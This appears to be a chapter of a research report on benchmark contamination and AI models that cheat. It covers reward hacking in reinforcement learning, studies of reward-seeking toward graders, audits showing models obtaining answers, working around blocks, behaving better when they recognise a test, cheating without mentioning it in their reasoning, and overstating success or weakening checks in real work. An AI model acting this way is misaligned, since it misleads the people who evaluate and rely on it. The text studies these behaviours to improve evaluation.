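Keeping questions private is a more direct defence against contamination. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of original programming tasks, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. The testing company Artificial Analysis has also shifted its overall index towards private tests and tests with withheld answers, which make up 60% of the version it announced in October, according to EconoTimes (2026).

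Keeping test questions secret has drawbacks. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI had published the tasks, but with a private test outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. The questions also may not stay secret, because they reach a developer's computers whenever its model takes the test there. A private test also needs a limit on attempts, since secrecy doesn't stop a developer from submitting many versions. On a test with 76 tasks, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the best of ten equally good versions could gain almost nine points by luck if their errors were independent.

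*ExpertCrowd-SWE* publishes some tasks and withholds others, which also retests each new model automatically if the two groups are equally difficult. If one model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, and its rivals don't, contamination is a likely reason.

Withheld tests also reveal gaming in ordinary software. For *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the programmer Dan Luu had an AI agent spend a month writing a text-search program. It was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on the benchmark the agent had worked on, but about ten times slower on a different one, where some searches took too long to finish. After Luu told the agent that a hidden benchmark would also count, the program did moderately better on other tests.

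Another option is to ask whether people would use the result. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the software's maintainers AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. This suggests that a pass often overstates how useful a fix is, even without contamination.

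Judgements like these are expensive, and the four maintainers METR recruited covered 95 of the 500 tasks. Human judges can also prefer polished work to correct work, as Arena visitors may do. A high rejection rate changes the ranking of models only if judges reject some models' fixes more often than others'.

A company choosing a coding model can run its own retest. It can collect problems that its engineers recently fixed in private software, give them to each model, and have the same engineers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. With 100 problems, it would probably notice a gap of 15 or 20 percentage points between two models, but not the two or three points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard.

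## Training experiments and audits of AI models that cheat

Contamination inflates a model's score because of what the model learned before the test. A model can also game a test while taking it, for example by searching the internet for a published solution instead of working one out. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes any behaviour that earns a high score more likely, including gaming.

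### Training as selection among behaviours

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, often several times each. An automatic grader scores every attempt, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote. Training then adjusts the model to do more of what the high-scoring attempts did. This can teach the model to cheat without anyone wanting it to, just as careless research arose in the simulated laboratories without anyone deciding to do it.

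Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a hard programming task. Cheating passes the grader's tests 80% of the time and honest work passes 20% of the time. In a simplified version of training, each behaviour grows in proportion to its average score, which gives:

new odds of cheating = old odds × (pass rate when cheating ÷ pass rate when honest)

The odds start at 1 to 99 and quadruple in every round. The table compares this task with an easier one and a harder one on which cheating works equally well.

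| Honest attempts that pass | Growth in the odds of cheating per round | Cheating after one round | Cheating after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | ×1 | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | ×4 | 4% | 39% |
| 2% | ×40 | 29% | 99.8% |

A very hard task is the closest thing in training to a contest with very few places, since hardly any honest attempt succeeds. Cheating spreads fastest on such tasks and is hardest to stop. To make cheating less common, the developer's checks would have to reject more than 75% of the passes obtained by cheating on the middle task, and more than 97.5% on the hardest one. If the model never cheats, however, training has no cheating to reinforce.

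The Price equation, from biology, is a general form of this rule. With simple copying, the change in a trait's share over one round equals the covariance between the trait and the score, divided by the average score. A trait can therefore spread just by occurring together with high scores, even if nobody thought about it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a grader that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The grader happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on such creatures.

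Real training is more complicated than this because everything a model does depends on the same billions of internal numbers, so learning to cheat on one kind of task can change how it behaves on another. This may favour a general strategy called reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader rewards and aims for that. Reward-seeking isn't gaming when the grader rewards the right thing, because the model then does the task properly.

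The variety of training tasks may affect whether a model learns narrow tricks or a general habit of reward-seeking. Suppose a training run lasts 12 rounds, and a useful behaviour doubles its odds in each round where it applies. If all the tasks are of one kind, the odds of a trick that works only on those tasks and the odds of reward-seeking both grow 4,096-fold, so whichever started out more common stays ahead. If the rounds are divided equally among four kinds of task, the odds of each narrow trick grow only eightfold. The odds of reward-seeking still grow 4,096-fold, so it could start out 500 times rarer than the tricks and overtake them.

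*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the tasks must be for it to prevail, and this threshold is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. The researchers tested the framework on several training set-ups, but the prediction about reward-seeking still depends on how well a model transfers what it learns about one grader to another.

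### What a developer can do that an employer can't

Developers have so far had only partial success in controlling gaming in AI training, though it should be easier there than in a human contest. A developer can change the grader, read the model's attempts and written reasoning, and retrain the model if it behaves badly, whereas an employer can choose among applicants but can't change them.

Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Rogero reports broad agreement that tasks with fewer loopholes lead to less gaming. But models often look for another loophole when one is closed. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked one route to the answers, the models tried to get around the block.

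Developers can also have a second AI model search the first one's written reasoning for plans to cheat. If they penalise those plans during training, the first model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. Developers may also fail to notice cheating. In 2026, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months. According to Rogero, OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July, and by then its training had been reinforcing the behaviour.

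In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to game its training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this misbehaviour in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks. An Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

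A less obvious remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that gaming the task is allowed. A model that then uses a loophole is following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the gaming. Rogero considers it one of the more successful methods, but it has known gaps and nobody fully understands why it works.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that inoculation prompting can let a well-intentioned model score nearly as well as a reward-seeking one, which would weaken selection for reward-seeking. It also describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour. For instance, a model might try to please its grader solely to avoid being changed.

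### Whether training teaches a model to please its grader

A model that aims to get a high score from its grader and a model that aims to do what its developer intends behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a situation where the grader rewards something the developer doesn't intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other texts, then trained two copies of a model on opposite versions of them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task in which finishing the work conflicted with keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

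The researchers could have stated the grader's preferences in the instructions instead, but a model might not believe the instructions or might recognise the set-up as a test. They studied an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on ability and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
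|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Learning that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. The late model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so breaking it was normal behaviour for that model on this task. But a developer who tested this model only where it expected honesty to earn a high score would have seen it keep its promise nine times out of ten.

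Højmark and colleagues also tested choices that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. As training continued, the model sided more often with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, on average across 14 programming evaluations. Its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so it wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

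To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. They also used it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Training a model to cheat on some tasks seems to make it more responsive to graders in general.

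The o3 results come from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The versions that OpenAI released also had safety training, which may have changed this behaviour. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a project for a short course, and Olmo 3 may have had less reinforcement learning than o3 or fewer chances to cheat during it. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

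Reward-seeking also needn't come at the expense of skill. The o3 run was meant to improve the model's abilities, so the late stage was presumably both better at programming and more inclined to side with the grader. A developer who chose the highest-scoring stage would then be selecting for reward-seeking without giving up skill.

### How often models cheat in tests

The security company Dreadnode measured how much gaming raises scores on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises in which a model has to solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models attempted 23 exercises under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 attempts. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program examined the record of every attempt, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

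Under neutral instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without cheating. All but one model cheated. These percentages imply the following numbers of attempts.

| | Attempts | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cheating | 167 | 78 | 47% |
| Without cheating | 339 | 132 | 39% |
| All | 506 | 210 | 41.5% |

Attempts that involved cheating made up 33% of all attempts and 37% of passes. Cheating probably helped more than this weak selection effect suggests. If models cheat mostly on exercises they can't solve, then without cheating those attempts would have passed far less often than the honest ones.

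The 26.1% figure may also understate the share of exercises the models could have solved honestly, because a model that looked up a solution might have found one by itself. The neutral instructions did not forbid searching for answers, so some of what Kouremetis counts as cheating was only rule exploitation.

Earlier audits of the same benchmark found much less cheating. One found it in 0.3% of all records, and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. Dreadnode's models could search the web, which may explain part of the difference. Also, an audit that examines only successes misses every failed attempt to cheat.

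Dreadnode also tried telling the models not to cheat. In its strictest warning, it listed the forbidden actions and told the models that any of them would mean automatic failure. The share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before. In tests that METR published in 2025, instructions made little difference. A model that gamed a task 80% of the time did so just as often when METR added "Please do not cheat".

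### Whether cheating changes the ranking

Cheating raised the scores of some models in Dreadnode's audit up to fivefold. Because it inflated some models' scores more than others', it could easily put a worse model ahead of a better one. For example, a model that solves 10% of the exercises honestly but raises its score to 50% by cheating would outrank one that solves 40% without cheating.

But uneven inflation doesn't always change the order. A model that solves one of the 23 exercises honestly and passes four more by cheating also inflates its score fivefold, yet it would still rank near the bottom. The average inflation is therefore a poor measure of displacement. With so few exercises, even a real change in the order would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the score of a model that can solve 30% of such exercises would have a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

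*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat. The tests covered the more capable models of mid-2026. They also used hacking exercises, and counted as cheating any action that the rules banned or that fell outside the task's scope. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs for each model.

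| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If all these attempts had turned a failure into a pass, GPT-5.4 would have gained 6.3 points on Claude Mythos Preview. A gain of that size could reverse the order of two closely matched models but couldn't lift a weak model far up the ranking. The true rates of cheating may be higher, because AISI's automatic monitor misses some cases. AISI also checks records by hand to keep successful cheating out of the scores it publishes.

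Whether gaming distorts a ranking depends partly on whether better models game more. AISI found no clear trend with ability and thinks the rate of cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, although each found one company's models to be an exception, and another in which more capable models cheated less. The correlation between skill and gaming seems to vary from one benchmark to another, so there is no standard correction for it.

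Cheating may be most common where an honest solution is hardest to find, as the training calculation suggests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models new programming problems in an environment where they couldn't obtain the answers. Nearly every model tried to obtain them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn this shortcut in training environments that leak the answers. Because the attempts couldn't succeed, they didn't inflate any scores, so a ranking from this environment should still reflect skill.

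Evaluators shouldn't assume that a model would have failed every task on which it cheated. In June 2026, the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. Yet the newer Claude Opus 5 solved almost all of a repaired version of the benchmark without internet access. The comparison is imperfect because the models were different and the tasks differed slightly.

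### Less gaming or better recognition of tests

More recent results look much better for some developers. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published the rates at which models gamed 25 scenarios. InternetUA reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results.

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
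| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between companies are too large to be due to chance unless a few odd scenarios dominated the results. They also fit AISI's view that training methods matter more than ability. But the figures can't be compared directly with AISI's from July, because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ, so the two sets don't show that OpenAI's rate has fallen from about 12% to below 1%.

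OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models to game tasks less, or the models may have become better at recognising tests and behave well mainly when they recognise one. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader and its user as a test and sided with the user. They chose the example as an illustration, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

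A test in November 2026 gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated at a rate of 34% normally and 7% when the testers told it that it was being tested. If it behaves in the same way whenever it recognises a test for itself, its measured rate would be:

measured rate = (share of tests recognised × 7%) + (share not recognised × 34%)

A model that recognised half of the tests would have a measured cheating rate of about 20%, and one that recognised 90% of them would have a rate of about 10%. An evaluator who saw only the 10% rate could easily conclude that the model had nearly stopped cheating, although it would still cheat about a third of the time when it saw no sign of a test.

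The November result covers one model on one set of tasks, and it may not apply to models that have to work out for themselves that they are being tested. Telling the model about the test may also have acted as a reminder of the rules. Dreadnode's strictest warning, which began by saying that the evaluation was monitored, reduced cheating by a similar amount. But that warning also listed forbidden actions and threatened a penalty, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from mentioning an evaluation.

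Test recognition alone also cannot easily explain Gray Swan's results. Fable 5.2's rate there was 4.1%, lower than its rate in November when it knew for certain it was in a test. Gray Swan's scenarios may have been less tempting. Recognising a test also helps a model only if it has learned to behave better in tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash might recognise just as many tests and game them anyway.

A model may cheat or recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the task nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading.

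Records of ordinary use provide a better check, because they contain fewer signs of a test that could affect a model's behaviour. In August 2026 the AI research organisation Transluce examined real programming sessions for behaviour such as models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Rogero reports that both were common and that nearly 2% of the cases were severe. Repeating this analysis for the newest models would help show whether their low rates of such behaviour in tests carry over to real work.

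### What a high score can show

A high score is good evidence of skill if the model had no access to the answers or if someone has checked how it got its score, but much weaker evidence otherwise. If an evaluator knows only that a model passed an exercise, the rates in Dreadnode's audit imply about a 63% chance that it did so without cheating. The chance would be lower for a model that cheats more than average, and probably for a harder exercise too.

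Højmark and colleagues also point out that a reward-seeking model has as much reason to pass a test of honesty or obedience as a model that really follows its developer's intentions. If both always pass, a high score doesn't help to distinguish between them.

More testing helps distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developer's intentions only if the two behave differently in the tests. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be either kind, and that in a test disguised as ordinary work, a reward-seeking model passes half the time while the other kind always passes. After one pass, the model is twice as likely to follow its developer's intentions as to be reward-seeking, and after five independent passes it is 32 times as likely. But if a reward-seeking model would recognise every test and always pass, even 50 passes would leave the evaluator as unsure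 as before.

Publishing rates of cheating may also make them less informative. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that its results will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. Such competition would reward developers who reduce cheating in general, but also those who train their models on scenarios that resemble Gray Swan's. Gray Swan could tell the two apart by writing new scenarios that look like ordinary work and checking whether the ranking stays the same.
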